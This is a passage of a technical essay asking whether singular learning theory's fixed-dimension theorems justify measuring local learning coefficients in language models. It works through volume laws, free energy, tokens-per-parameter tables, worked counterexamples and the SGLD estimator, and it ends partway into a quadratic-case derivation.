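# Do fixed-dimension asymptotics justify measuring local learning coefficients in large language models?

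## The local learning coefficient and two kinds of large-sample limit

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a trained neural network is near its current parameters. It describes how fast the volume of nearby parameter settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss approaches zero. When the LLC is low, many nearby settings do about as well, so it takes little information to specify one that is good enough. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded around 2001. Researchers now use estimates of it to follow neural networks, including language models, through training.

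Watanabe's main theorems describe what happens as the amount of data grows without bound and the number of parameters stays fixed. Large language models commonly train on only tens of tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter. Whether the theorems are relevant to such models is disputed, and the dispute depends on a few definitions.

### Loss, posterior and singular models

A statistical model with d parameters, collected in a vector w, assigns a probability p(x|w) to every possible data point x. In a language model, each data point is a token together with the text before it. The population loss L(w) is the average of −log p(x|w) over the true distribution of the data. It can't be computed exactly because the true distribution is unknown. The empirical loss L_n(w) is the average of −log p(x|w) over the n samples in a training run.

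Singular learning theory concerns Bayesian learning, which starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each parameter setting w is before any data arrive. The learner multiplies the prior by the probability that each setting gives to the data, then rescales to get the posterior, which is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−n·L_n(w)). Here L_n(w) is the empirical loss on n samples. A setting whose empirical loss exceeds the best by 1/n keeps about 37% of the weight it would otherwise have, and one that exceeds it by 10/n keeps less than one part in twenty thousand. So n samples are enough to distinguish good settings from bad ones down to loss differences of order 1/n.

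Engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference. This method repeatedly adjusts a single setting of the parameters to reduce the loss on small batches of data. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls it a central open question whether the Bayesian theory also predicts the solutions that gradient descent finds.

Classical statistics deals with regular models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the LLC, calls a model regular if different parameter values always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix has no direction in which it vanishes. This matrix measures how strongly the predictions respond to small parameter changes. Any other model is singular. The smallest example of a singular network has two weights, a and b, and predicts y = a·b·x. Doubling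 a and halving b leaves the predictions unchanged because they depend only on the product of the weights. If the correct output is always zero, the best settings are all the points on the two axes of the (a, b) plane.

Larger networks have plenty of the same kind of slack. Levine notes that if a column of one weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can change freely. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, Watanabe (2024) remarks that the matrix of second derivatives of the loss near the solution that training finds generally has a rank far below d.

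### The learning coefficient as a rate of shrinking volume

Let w₀ be a best parameter and K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) the excess loss. The parameters with K(w) below a tolerance ε occupy some volume V(ε). Watanabe showed that, for a loss that is analytic (equal to its own Taylor series near every point), this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0,

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number, and m is its multiplicity, a whole number between 1 and d. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT, and many papers use that name.

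Four small cases show the law at work, each on parameters between −1 and 1.

If K = w², then K ≤ ε on an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. If K = w₁² + w₂², then K ≤ ε on a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. The function K = w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, and K ≤ ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is only 1/4.

The fourth case is K = w₁²·w₂², which up to a constant factor is the loss of the two-weight network above when the correct output is zero. The region where |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε is a cross-shaped neighbourhood of the two axes. Integrating over one quadrant and multiplying by four gives an area of 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε). The second term dominates for small ε, so m = 2 and λ = 1/2, the same λ as for a regular model with one parameter.

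| Excess loss K | V(ε) | λ | m | Share of parameters with K ≤ 10⁻⁴ | Share with K ≤ 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 3.2% |
| w₁²·w₂² | 4ε^(1/2) + 2ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.79% |

In the last row, the volume falls by a factor of about 7 between the two tolerances, whereas a pure square-root law would give 10. Estimating the exponent from those two volumes would give 0.43 instead of 0.5. The exponent is defined in the limit ε → 0, and the apparent exponent at any usable tolerance may differ from it.

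*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) gives a general method for losses too complicated to integrate by hand. A theorem of Hironaka guarantees new coordinates u in which K becomes a product of even powers u_j^(2k_j) and the volume element gains factors u_j^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest of the numbers (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. The loss w⁴ needs no change of coordinates, and k = 2 and h = 0 give λ = 1/4. For w₁²·w₂², both coordinates give 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The sum w₁² + w₂² is not a product, but substituting w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂ turns it into u₁²(1 + u₂²). The factor 1 + u₂² is never zero, so it does not affect λ. The substitution multiplies the volume element by u₁, so k = 1, h = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before.

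λ can also be interpreted in terms of information. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) describes it as the number of additional bits needed to halve an already small error. A regular model with d parameters needs half a bit per parameter for each halving, so λ = d/2. A singular model can need far fewer bits, and the number depends on the data as well as the architecture.

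### Free energy and generalization

The link between this geometry and learning runs through the free energy,

F_n = −log ∫ φ(w)·exp(−n·L_n(w)) dw,

which is minus the logarithm of the total posterior weight before rescaling. One can also take the integral over just a region of parameters, and the region with the lower free energy is the one the posterior favours.

A rough argument shows how λ enters. With n samples, the settings that keep appreciable weight are those with excess loss up to about 1/n, and each contributes roughly exp(−n·L_n(w₀)). Their volume, by the law above with ε = 1/n, is about n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). Multiplying the two and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

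F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows with d fixed.

The first term measures how well the best parameter fits the data, and the second is a complexity penalty. For a regular model with a prior that is positive at the best parameter, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the penalty reduces to the classical (d/2)·log n. With a million samples, the penalty is about 6,900 in natural-log units for a regular model with a thousand parameters, and about 1,400 for a singular model of the same size with λ = 100.

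The same λ also governs prediction error. Bayesian generalization error is the gap between the true distribution and the predictions obtained by averaging over the posterior. Its expected value is the expected increase in free energy from n to n + 1 samples, minus the entropy of the data, which no model can remove. Since λ·log(n + 1) − λ·log n is about λ/n, the error should be about λ/n. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2020) sketches this derivation. Subtracting two asymptotic formulas does not prove the result, because the neglected terms could be larger than the difference, but the theorem as Levine states it includes λ/n as a separate conclusion. A Bayesian learner with plenty of data therefore generalizes as though it had 2λ parameters.

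### Making the coefficient local

Watanabe's λ describes a model over all its parameter values, but someone who has trained a network wants to know about the one setting, w*, that training produced. Lau and colleagues measure volume only within a small closed ball around w*, chosen so that no point in it has a lower population loss than w*. The local learning coefficient λ(w*) is the exponent with which the volume of {w in the ball: L(w) − L(w*) < ε} shrinks as ε → 0. If the ball is the entire parameter space and w* is a global minimum, λ(w*) equals the ordinary learning coefficient, which is the smallest local coefficient among all global minima.

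Parameter settings with identical loss can have different LLCs. If K = w₁²·w₂⁴, every point on either axis is a perfect solution. Near (0, ½), K is approximately a multiple of w₁², and the LLC is 1/2. Near (½, 0), it is approximately a multiple of w₂⁴, and the LLC is 1/4. Although both solutions have the same loss, a Bayesian posterior puts a growing share of its weight near the second as data accumulate.

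The free energy formula then applies region by region, with λ(w*) in place of λ, and gives an explicit trade-off between fit and simplicity. Suppose one region has an LLC lower by 10 and a loss higher by 0.001 than another. Ignoring the smaller terms, the simpler region has the lower free energy while 0.001·n < 10·log n, or up to about 117,000 samples. Beyond that, the better-fitting region has the lower free energy. Transitions of this kind guide researchers in developmental interpretability, who try to understand a network by finding the stages in which its structure forms during training.

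Lau and colleagues need two conditions to extend the formula to a ball. The point w* must be at least as degenerate as any equally good point near it. The model must also satisfy "relatively finite variance", which requires that the log-ratio of the best model's probabilities to those of a nearby model vary little whenever its average is small. The second condition always holds when some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. They write that it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data.

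The LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of a network's coordinates, whereas many older measures of flatness change. This invariance depends on the limit ε → 0. Lau and colleagues prove the invariance by noting that such a change multiplies the volume by a factor between two constants, which cannot affect an exponent in the limit. At a fixed ε the volume does change, and they point out that the invariance fails there.

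### Fixed-dimension and proportional limits

Everything so far holds in the fixed-dimension limit, where n grows and d does not. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), which develops a version for finite samples, describes Watanabe's theory as "inherently asymptotic". A different tradition, with roots in statistical physics, uses the proportional limit, where the model grows with the data and the ratio of their sizes stays constant.

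| | Fixed-dimension limit | Proportional limit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters d | stays the same | grows without bound |
| Number of samples n | grows without bound | grows without bound, in step with d |
| Samples per parameter n/d | grows without bound | stays at a constant α |
| Typical use | Watanabe's theorems on free energy and generalization | statistical-physics analyses of large models |

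An argument for the second limit is that it resembles practice. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) gives the example of a two-layer network with 25,450 parameters, which can learn MNIST, a dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. That is about 2.4 samples per parameter, which is too few to treat the ratio as close to infinite.

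In this literature, d often stands for the input dimension rather than the number of parameters. The two grow at the same rate in *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (2024), where the number of samples grows in proportion to the input dimension and the number of hidden units stays finite. In wide networks, the number of parameters grows with the square of the input dimension. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) therefore lets the number of samples grow with the square too. In *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023), samples, input dimension and layer widths all grow in fixed proportion, which leaves fewer and fewer samples per parameter. For language models, the relevant ratio is tokens per parameter.

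Watanabe distinguishes his setting from the thermodynamic limit that physicists often take, in which the dimension of w goes to infinity. He agrees that this limit works for a learning machine with a homogeneous structure, such as one that computes a single inner product. But he thinks it may not exist for hierarchical networks with complicated singularities, and he leaves their large-scale behaviour for future study. So for a language model, we cannot simply replace one theory with the other.

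Dmitry Vaintrob, who admires much of the empirical work on the LLC, raises this difficulty in a post titled *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT is singular learning theory). He grants that for any fixed network the theory is exact beyond some sample size n, but objects that in the worst case this n may be exponential in some power of the number of parameters. He adds that almost any small perturbation of a loss function removes its exact singularities.

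A one-dimensional example shows this fragility. Adding a small term to the third case above gives K = w⁴ + 0.01·w². By the definition, λ is now 1/2, as for any ordinary quadratic valley. But at a tolerance of 0.01, which corresponds to about a hundred samples, the volume shrinks with an apparent exponent of 0.26, close to the 0.25 that w⁴ alone would give. The quadratic term dominates only when the tolerance is well below 10⁻⁴, and at 10⁻⁶ the apparent exponent is 0.495. A measurement at the coarse scale would correctly describe the shape of the valley at that scale, which is a different quantity from λ.

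In practice, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling parameter settings near w* and recording how much the loss rises, always at some finite scale. In a second post, *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob contends that outside two special cases such an estimate does not mainly reflect the geometry of a singularity. Lau and colleagues make a modest claim for large networks. Where nobody knows the true coefficient, they find value in comparing estimates between models that share a context, such as models that differ only in learning rate. Neither the definition nor the theorem explains what a measured coefficient means if a language model is not in the fixed-dimension limit.

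## What the theorems prove, and how few tokens per parameter language models have

Developers of open-weight language models often publish the number of parameters, d, and the number of tokens in the training run, n. The ratio n/d goes to infinity in Watanabe's setting, but in published training runs it ranges from below one to about fifteen thousand.

### Tokens per parameter in published models

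The usual reference point is the Chinchilla rule, which says how to split a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and a longer training run. It is named after a model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, summarises the rule as 20 tokens per parameter. It adds that developers who want a model that is cheap to run train small models on about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

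The token and parameter counts in the table below come from the developers' reports and model descriptions, and each ratio is tokens divided by parameters. Some of the models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. For these, the last two columns give the number of parameters that process any one token and the ratio computed from that number.

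| Model (developer, year) | Parameters d | Tokens n | n/d | Active parameters | n / active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | all | 20 |
| Pythia, smallest (EleutherAI, 2023) | 70 million | 0.3 trillion | 4,300 | all | 4,300 |
| Pythia, largest (EleutherAI, 2023) | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 25 | all | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, 2024) | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 1,900 | all | 1,900 |
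| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | all | 39 |
| SmolLM2 135M (Hugging Face, 2024) | 135 million | 2 trillion | 15,000 | all | 15,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 37 billion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 1.04 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 32 billion | 480 |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai, 2025) | 355 billion | 23 trillion | 65 | 32 billion | 720 |
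| Trinity Large (Arcee AI, 2026) | 400 billion | 17 trillion | 43 | 13 billion | 1,300 |

"Tens of tokens per parameter" is accurate for large models, which have between 15 and 65, but too low by a factor of a hundred or more for small ones. The Pythia suite contains both kinds because EleutherAI trained all its models on the same 300 billion or so tokens. Comparing LLCs across the suite therefore means comparing models at very different distances from the fixed-dimension limit.

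For a mixture-of-experts model, d in the theorems is the total number of parameters, because the posterior is a distribution over all the weights. Dividing the number of training tokens by the number of parameters active for each token gives a ratio that no part of the model has. In DeepSeek-V3, each layer of experts sends a token to 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert learns from about one token in 32.

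Kim and colleagues also trained networks of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text, or 1.3 to 0.14 tokens per parameter. With standard settings, the largest network did worse than one less than half its size. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, up to about thirty times the usual one, the loss on new text kept falling as the networks grew.

Classical statistics cannot account for that. Under the rule for regular models, a network with d parameters would have an excess loss of d/2n, which here is 3.5 nats per token. By the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted, the network's entire loss is about 3.5, and most of that must be the unavoidable uncertainty of text. So the raw number of parameters is a poor measure of how much a network has to learn. The fixed-dimension theorems imply that a Bayesian learner with plenty of data behaves as though it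 had 2λ parameters, so the ratio that matters may be n/2λ. But using that ratio to argue that the theorems apply assumes that they do.

### What twenty samples per parameter do to a regression

The simplest version of the objection is that n/d is small, so results about infinite n/d don't apply. Ordinary least squares is a good test case because we know the exact answer at every n.

Suppose that the output is a linear function of d inputs plus noise of variance σ², and that the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The fitted weights differ from the true ones by a random vector with covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the n-by-d matrix of inputs. The excess risk is the extra squared error on a fresh input, and it equals σ² times the expected trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹. For Gaussian inputs that matrix has mean I/(n − d − 1), where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

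excess risk = σ²·d/(n − d − 1), provided that n > d + 1.

The fixed-dimension result is a squared error of σ²·d/n. Dividing by 2σ² converts it to log-loss and gives d/(2n), which is the λ/n of singular learning theory with λ = d/2.

| n/d | Exact excess risk (large d, σ² = 1) | Classical value d/n | Exact value is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 25% |
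| 20 | 0.0526 | 0.0500 | 5% |
| 40 | 0.0256 | 0.0250 | 2.6% |
| 400 | 0.00251 | 0.00250 | 0.25% |

At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the asymptotic formula for linear regression is off by one part in nineteen. The error depends only on the ratio, so it remains when the model and the data grow in proportion, and the two limits give different answers. But a 5% error would matter to almost nobody comparing the complexity of two networks. A ratio of 20 is therefore an objection only if there is reason to think that neural networks approach their limits more slowly than linear regression does.

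### Where the remainder comes from

Watanabe's theorem applies to a fixed model, prior and data source. It shows that as n grows, the distribution of the remainder in the free energy formula approaches a fixed limit. It does not show how large the remainder is in that limit or how quickly its distribution converges, and it does not compare models of different sizes. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a post that disputes the theory's relevance to deep learning, correctly includes the word "eventually" when it states one of the theorem's consequences, that points with a low learning coefficient will *eventually* dominate the posterior.

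The derivation shows what goes into the remainder. Lang, in *Leon Lang's Shortform*, gives a sketch of it. Let K_n(w) be the average, over the n samples, of the log-ratio between the true probability of a sample and the probability that w assigns to it. The total posterior weight, measured against the truth, is then Z_n = ∫ φ(w)·exp(−n·K_n(w)) dw. The sketch replaces K_n by its average K and studies

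Z̄(n) = ∫ φ(w)·exp(−n·K(w)) dw.

The tool for this is the zeta function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z·φ(w) dw. For K = w² and a uniform prior between −1 and 1, it equals 1/(2z + 1), which has a pole at z = −1/2, where the denominator is zero. In general, the pole nearest to zero lies at −λ and has order m, and it adds a term proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1) to Z̄(n). Poles farther from zero add terms with smaller powers of n.

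The remainder includes the constant in front of the main term and the contributions of the further poles. With many parameters there can be many poles with large coefficients, and at moderate n the sum of their contributions may exceed the main term.

Replacing K_n by K adds a second contribution. Lang writes Z̄(n) as the average of Z_n over data sets, which is convenient but not exact. For every setting w, exp(−n·K_n(w)) is a likelihood ratio whose average is 1, so the average of Z_n is 1 at every n. Rare data sets, on which a wrong setting happens to look far better than the truth, keep the average at 1. Watanabe's proof shows that the gap between K_n and K adds only a bounded random amount to the free energy as n grows. For a regular model that amount averages −d/2, so its average size is proportional to d.

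A regression shows how large the remainder can be. Take noise of variance 1, inputs of length 1 spread evenly over d perpendicular directions, and weights that follow a standard normal prior. The expected complexity penalty then has a closed form:

(d/2)·log(1 + n/d), where the theorem's leading term is (d/2)·log n.

For large n, the true penalty and its leading term differ by (d/2)·log d. This difference doesn't depend on n, so the theorem is correct. But with a million parameters and twenty million samples, the true penalty is about 1.5 million and the leading term is 8.4 million. The leading term would be within 10% of the true penalty only if n reached about d¹¹, or 10⁶⁶ samples.

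Because of this discrepancy, the leading terms can favour a different model from the one the posterior favours. Suppose a smaller model uses only half of the million directions and a larger one uses them all. According to the leading terms, the larger model is favoured if its extra half-million weights lower the loss by at least 0.21 per sample. The closed form puts the threshold at about 0.038. For any improvement between those numbers, the leading terms favour the smaller model and the posterior favours the larger one.

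The same formula gives a much better result for the penalty's growth rate. If n increases by 1%, the leading term predicts an increase of 1% of d/2. The exact increase is smaller by the factor n/(n + d), which is 0.95 at twenty samples per parameter. At that ratio, a million-parameter regression is far from its limit in free energy but within 5% of its limit in growth rate. The least-squares table looked reassuring because prediction error depends on the growth rate.

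### A model that needs exponentially many samples

For a singular model, even the slope may be far off. Suppose a model multiplies its input by ten weights in turn, each between −1 and 1, and the correct output is always zero. The excess loss is then K = (w₁·w₂·…·w₁₀)², up to a constant factor. All ten coordinates attain the minimum in Watanabe's formula, so λ = 1/2 and m = 10.

The share of parameter settings with K ≤ ε also has an exact form. Writing t for ½·log(1/ε), it is

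√ε · (1 + t + t²/2! + … + t⁹/9!).

The asymptotic law keeps only the last term in the bracket. That term dominates when t is much larger than ten, but t grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. At ε = 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to a million samples, 84% of settings already pass, because a product of ten numbers smaller than one is nearly always tiny. The apparent exponent is 0.06 at a million samples and 0.21 at a trillion, while the true value is 0.5. It comes within 10% of the true value at around 10⁷⁷ samples.

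The constant in the free energy formula causes the same problem. At a million samples, λ·log n is 6.9, while the constant part of the remainder is log(2⁹·9!), or 19. For a chain of d weights, this constant grows roughly as d·log d, and the number of samples needed to reach the limit grows exponentially with d.

With a trillion samples for ten weights, n/d is a hundred billion and the limit is still far off, whereas linear regression is close to its limiting error at n/d = 20. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how close the limit is.

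The chain is an extreme case, since no engineer builds a network that shrinks its signal at every step. But it confirms that the worst case in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, where the required n is exponential in a power of d, can occur. Vaintrob concedes that in many areas of mathematical modelling, a modest time turns out to be enough even though the theory allows for exponentially long waits. He objects to people assuming that a modest time will be enough.

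Kim and colleagues provide some evidence about real language models, although they were not testing singular learning theory. They measured how the loss on new text falls as the training data grow from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, either choosing the best model size for each amount of data or extrapolating to infinitely large models. Under every training recipe, the excess loss shrank roughly as n^(−0.24), so doubling the data removed about 15% of it. If it shrank as λ/n, as in the theorem, doubling the data would remove half.

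This does not refute the theorem, because the theorem assumes a fixed model and Kim and colleagues let the model grow. They also trained by gradient descent and describe their fitted laws as noisy. But in practice, developers scale language models by growing the model with the data. If we write the excess loss as λ/n under that scaling, λ has to grow roughly as n^0.76. Because λ would then change whenever the data set grew, it could not be determined from the fixed-dimension limit of a single model.

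### Assumptions besides the limit

The theorems also assume that the samples are independent draws from one distribution. Tokens aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share almost all of their context and a document about cricket repeats the same words. Treating each document as a sample would fix this, but with documents of a thousand tokens, Llama 3.1 405B would have been trained on 0.04 samples per parameter instead of 39.

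That change doesn't affect the posterior, which depends only on the total log-probability of the text, or the free energy. But λ·log n falls by λ·log 1000, or about 6.9λ, so the remainder must rise by the same amount. The remainder cannot be negligible in both descriptions of the same posterior, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them.

Repeated text raises a related problem. With the stronger penalty on weights, Kim and colleagues got the best results from their smaller single networks by passing over the 200 million tokens sixteen times, and a second reading is not a new independent sample. (Researchers who estimate the LLC also choose an n inside the sampling procedure, and that number need not match any of these counts.)

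The loss must also be analytic in the parameters. In exact arithmetic, networks built from smooth activation functions such as GELU or SiLU, which many current language models use, meet this condition, but networks with the older ReLU function do not, because ReLU has a corner at zero. Computers also round every weight, so the loss they compute changes in steps at a fine enough scale.

No language model reproduces the true distribution of text, so relatively finite variance has to be assumed. Without this assumption, the theorem does not guarantee that the remainder stays bounded in n.

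The theorems also describe a Bayesian learner, not gradient descent. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, made this point while disputing the claim in the post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory cannot explain generalization. He calls the λ/n result a very satisfying answer to how Bayesian learners generalize. It covers the average case instead of the worst one, and λ depends on the data, the prior and the way parameters map to predictions, while older measures depend only on the set of functions the model can express. He also says that it leaves out networks trained by gradient descent to a single best setting, and behaviour at finite sample sizes. He suggests that the post might better have said that the deep learning community is interested in something the theory doesn't currently provide.

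### Exact and approximate singularities

The most troublesome assumption is that the singularity is exact. Vaintrob argues that researchers typically find an idealised solution that a network seems to implement, whose idealised loss has a singularity, and expect the coefficient of that singularity to describe the network. The theorem justifies this only if the idealised loss equals the true population loss exactly, and in practice there is always some discrepancy. A network that adds numbers on a clock face may approximate smooth waves with a finite set of points, approximate a polynomial with sigmoid functions, or have limited numerical precision. Losses with a nontrivial singularity are infinitely rare among all possible losses, so the discrepancy will almost surely remove the singularity. By this argument, the true λ is that of an ordinary quadratic valley, apart from small corrections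 due to exact symmetries of the architecture, which Vaintrob calls "gauge".

A small network shows how much a slight change in the target can change the learning coefficient λ. Suppose one weight a feeds a hundred output weights b₁ to b₁₀₀, so that output j is a·b_j·x. If the correct outputs are all zero, every setting with a = 0 is perfect and λ = 1/2. If the correct output is instead c·x, where c is a vector of a hundred numbers with length 0.001, the perfect settings form a curve, a·b = c. A step away from the curve in any of the hundred remaining directions raises the loss quadratically, so λ = 50. A regular model with the same 101 parameters has λ = 50.5. The difference of 1/2 arises because doubling a and halving every b leaves the outputs unchanged, whatever the target.

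Yet the network at a = 0 has an excess loss of only about one millionth. Until the learner has about a million samples, it can hardly distinguish the tiny target from zero, and the posterior behaves as though λ were 1/2. The exact coefficient of 50 is therefore useless at ten thousand samples, where the idealised coefficient of 1/2 is nearly right.

In this example the theorem gives 50, so it doesn't justify the 1/2 that a researcher would measure. The measurement may still be informative about the network at the scale where it was made, because 1/2 does describe which settings ten thousand samples would not rule out. The change between the two regimes is predictable here because it depends on a single small number, the length of c. A large network may have small numbers of every size, with no gap between them. Vaintrob considers that the usual situation, and he says that in two networks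 he has worked through, the singular prediction fails even as a first approximation.

He keeps the idea but proposes asking for which learning problems, amounts of data and scales some idealised singular loss describes Bayesian learning well enough. This has to be answered case by case, because the theorem guarantees nothing before the limit.

### The 2026 exchange on LessWrong

In 2026, two researchers argued over the same issue in the comments under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The post praises mean-field theory, which studies networks as their width goes to infinity. A commenter asked whether singular learning theory had not already explained why very large networks generalize.

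The sceptic in the exchange was apparently Kaarel Hänni, a collaborator of Vaintrob's whom the post thanks by name. The sceptic objected that the theory studies what happens as the number of data points goes to infinity, which is the opposite of the situation in a network with more parameters than data points. The sceptic also found this an odd setting for studying generalization, which is about guessing correctly after seeing little data.

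A researcher who works on the theory replied that this misdescribes it. In the researcher's view, most of the theory's nontrivial content concerns the difference between the population loss and the loss on a finite sample. Surprisingly, the geometry of the population loss governs generalization at finite n, and Watanabe's textbooks contain many examples that show this without enormous samples. The free energy formula is an expansion that is expected to become more accurate as n grows, but at any particular n the neglected terms may be larger than the ones it keeps. The same is true of the Laplace approximation, the standard method of replacing a peaked integral with a Gaussian one, and scientists constantly use such expansions with success. The researcher held that theory alone cannot determine where they are valid, and that "you have to actually do experiments".

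The sceptic agreed that it would be strange to rule out such techniques at finite n in principle. The remaining question was whether the λ·log n and log log n terms really exceed the neglected ones when the network is large compared with its data, or more exactly, whether they account for most of the difference in posterior weight between functions that fit the data equally well. The sceptic guessed that in most reasonable cases a Bayesian network already generalizes correctly at a considerably smaller n than is needed for the leading terms to dominate. The sceptic held this view strongly for very wide networks and fairly strongly for moderately large ones, admitted having no careful proof, and invited the defender to register an opposite guess.

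The million-parameter regression supports the sceptic on free energy. The model already predicts well at twenty samples per parameter, but the leading term needs 10⁶⁶ samples to come close to the penalty. The regression supports the defender on the slope, which is within 5% of its limiting value at twenty samples per parameter. However, it is a regular model, so it provides little evidence about the singular models that the two were arguing over.

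The sceptic raised another case, which fits the theory badly. Suppose that each label is +1 or −1, and that learning consists of discarding every parameter setting whose outputs miss the labels by more than a fixed margin. If a network can meet the margin with room to spare, the acceptable settings fill a solid region with no thin valley in it. The volume of settings with no errors does not shrink at all as the tolerance goes to zero, so λ = 0 throughout the inside of the region. Two functions that both fit the data then have the same coefficient, and the posterior chooses between them by how much prior volume each one occupies. That volume is a constant in the free energy, and in the usual expansion it belongs to the remainder. (A loss that counts errors is not analytic, so the theorems never claimed to cover this case.)

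The sceptic added that one could probably prove a generalization result for such learners without any reference to local geometry. *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* reports a talk by Hänni on joint work with Vaintrob that establishes a result of this kind. For certain scalings of the prior, and with what the post calls "various other important caveats", a Bayesian network of any size favours functions that a small circuit can compute. If the target has a small circuit, the network needs little data to predict it well. Where the result applies, it shows that large Bayesian networks can generalize for reasons outside the fixed-dimension expansion, but it does not show that the leading terms are small in networks of ordinary size.

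The two also disagreed about how to find out. The sceptic argued that, besides running experiments, one can estimate the neglected terms heuristically or solve particular cases exactly. The sceptic added that an estimator of the learning coefficient may return a number that is not close to it, so experiments might not measure what the experimenters believe.

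## What the estimator computes in a language model

The formula for the LLC estimate shows how far the estimate can be from the true coefficient. This gap does not depend on the number of training tokens.

### From the free energy to the estimate

In principle, one could compute the free energy of a small ball around w* and solve the free energy formula for the LLC. But nobody can compute the integral this requires for a network with millions of weights, and it is hard to keep a sampler inside a ball. Lau and colleagues therefore replace both the integral and the ball.

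They replace the ball with a soft pull towards w*. This gives the local posterior, a probability distribution over parameter settings w proportional to

exp{−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²}.

The loss has weight nβ, and the pull has strength γ, called the localization strength. In practice, L is the average loss on a finite sample of data.

They also replace the free energy with an average loss under this distribution, following a method that Watanabe published in 2013. The estimated LLC is

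λ̂ = nβ·(E[L(w)] − L(w*)),

where E is the average over the local posterior. One samples settings near w*, measures how much worse they are on average, and multiplies by nβ.

This could return the learning coefficient because of the volume law. If the volume of settings with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ, then the density of settings at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting that density by exp(−nβε) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives λ for any nβ large enough that the volume law holds at excess losses around λ/(nβ).

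When the volume law has a logarithmic factor, the estimate converges slowly to λ. For the two-weight network with K = w₁²·w₂² and no pull, λ is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.27 at nβ = 10 and 0.44 at nβ = 10⁶.

The estimator's pull toward the trained weights is only partly justified. Lau and colleagues show that the average loss matches the free energy of the softly localized region to leading order, with some coefficient on log n. They only conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC under certain conditions on γ, the strength of the pull, and they leave those conditions for future work.

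### Drawing the samples

To sample from the local posterior, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The sampler starts at w* and repeats one update:

w ← w + (ε/2)·[−nβ·∇L_m(w) + γ·(w* − w)] + noise.

Here ε is now the step size, ∇L_m is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of m samples, and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε in every coordinate. The gradient term moves the sampler towards lower loss, the second term pulls it back towards w*, and the noise makes it move randomly. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. The program records the loss along the way, discards an early stretch called the burn-in, and averages the rest.

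A single step size rarely suits a whole network, because the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues therefore estimated LLCs for the Pythia language models with a preconditioned sampler, which adapts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients (*Compressibility Measures Complexity*, 2025). If the noise is rescaled along with the gradient, a fixed set of step sizes changes how fast the sampler explores but not the distribution it samples from, apart from errors due to finite steps. If the step sizes change as the sampler moves, preserving that distribution exactly requires a further correction term.

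### The quadratic case

For a quadratic valley, we can calculate λ̂ without a sampler. Choose coordinates x_i, measured from w*, along which the loss has curvatures h_i:

L(w) = L(w*) + ½·Σ h_i·x_i².

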